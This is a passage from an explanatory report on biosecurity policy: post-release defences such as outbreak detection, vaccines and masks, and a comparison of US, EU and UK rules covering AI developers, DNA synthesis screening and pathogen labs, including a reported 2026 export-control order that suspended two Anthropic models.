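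*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that such a law might lead foreign suppliers to adopt American standards, even without a treaty, to keep their access to the American market. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for companies with only local customers.

### After a release

If every earlier barrier fails, the number of victims depends on how quickly people notice and respond. If cases of a contagious disease doubled every four days, noticing the outbreak 12 days sooner would mean responding when there were an eighth as many. Health authorities can look for unusual patterns in hospitals, test sewage and sequence samples from patients. But doctors and officials can mistake an attack for something ordinary, as the outbreak in The Dalles and the anthrax letters showed.

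Vaccines offer strong protection but arrive late. Britain approved the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Good masks and clean indoor air can help against airborne diseases from the first day, even before anyone identifies the pathogen. But masks and air-cleaning equipment must already be in place or in storage, and people must use them properly.

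These defences do not depend on whether the attacker used AI, or which one. They also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, and they do not require scientists to give up any research. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well as screening. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for investment in AI that could detect outbreaks and speed up the development of treatments, so AI may help defenders as well as attackers.

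The nine defences RAND proposes would reduce the harm from an attack rather than prevent it. They would do less against a chemical attack, whose victims may need an antidote within minutes or hours. RAND estimates that the most difficult of the nine will take more than four years to build, and open-weight models may improve a great deal in that time.

### What the law requires

The United States, Britain and all EU countries prohibit biological and chemical weapons, but their rules for companies whose products might help someone make such weapons are much less complete.

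| | Binding in December 2026 | Voluntary or not yet law |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| AI developers | California's law on safety disclosure | Companies' own safety policies |
| DNA | New policy for federally funded buyers, being phased in | Screening of other buyers |
| Pathogens | Select Agent Program | Guidance for much other laboratory work |
| **European Union** | | |
| AI developers | AI Act duties for the most capable general models | Code of practice |
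| DNA | No EU-wide duty to screen | Industry screening and a proposed Biotech Act |
| Materials | Export controls and limits on ingredients for explosives | Industry's own checks |
| **United Kingdom** | | |
| AI developers | No law specifically for advanced models | Testing by the AI Security Institute |
| DNA | No general duty to screen | Government guidance from 2024 |
| Pathogens | Security duties for laboratories with listed agents | Further good-practice guidance |

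The Congressional Research Service confirmed in November that Congress had passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. These laws make it easier to hold companies to their own policies, which the companies still write themselves. Anthropic has proposed adding mandatory tests and a government agency to oversee developers.

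The federal government has nevertheless intervened using export controls. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such controls on an AI model. The government was concerned about a weakness in the safeguards against cyberattacks, not biology. It did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not properly judge its legal basis. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned about two and a half weeks later. Such an order can shut down a closed model within hours, but people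 who have already downloaded an open-weight model would still have it.

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had to test them, reduce risks to society, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties with fines from August 2026. It exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those it classes as posing a systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists CBRN weapons among the risks they should assess. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed mandatory screening of DNA orders as part of its Biotech Act.

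Britain relies more on cooperation, though a 2001 anti-terrorism law requires laboratories that hold listed pathogens to tell the government and follow police advice on security. DNA companies follow the screening guidance voluntarily. The AI Security Institute has tested many of the leading models before release, but it needs the companies' agreement to get access and has no power to stop a launch.
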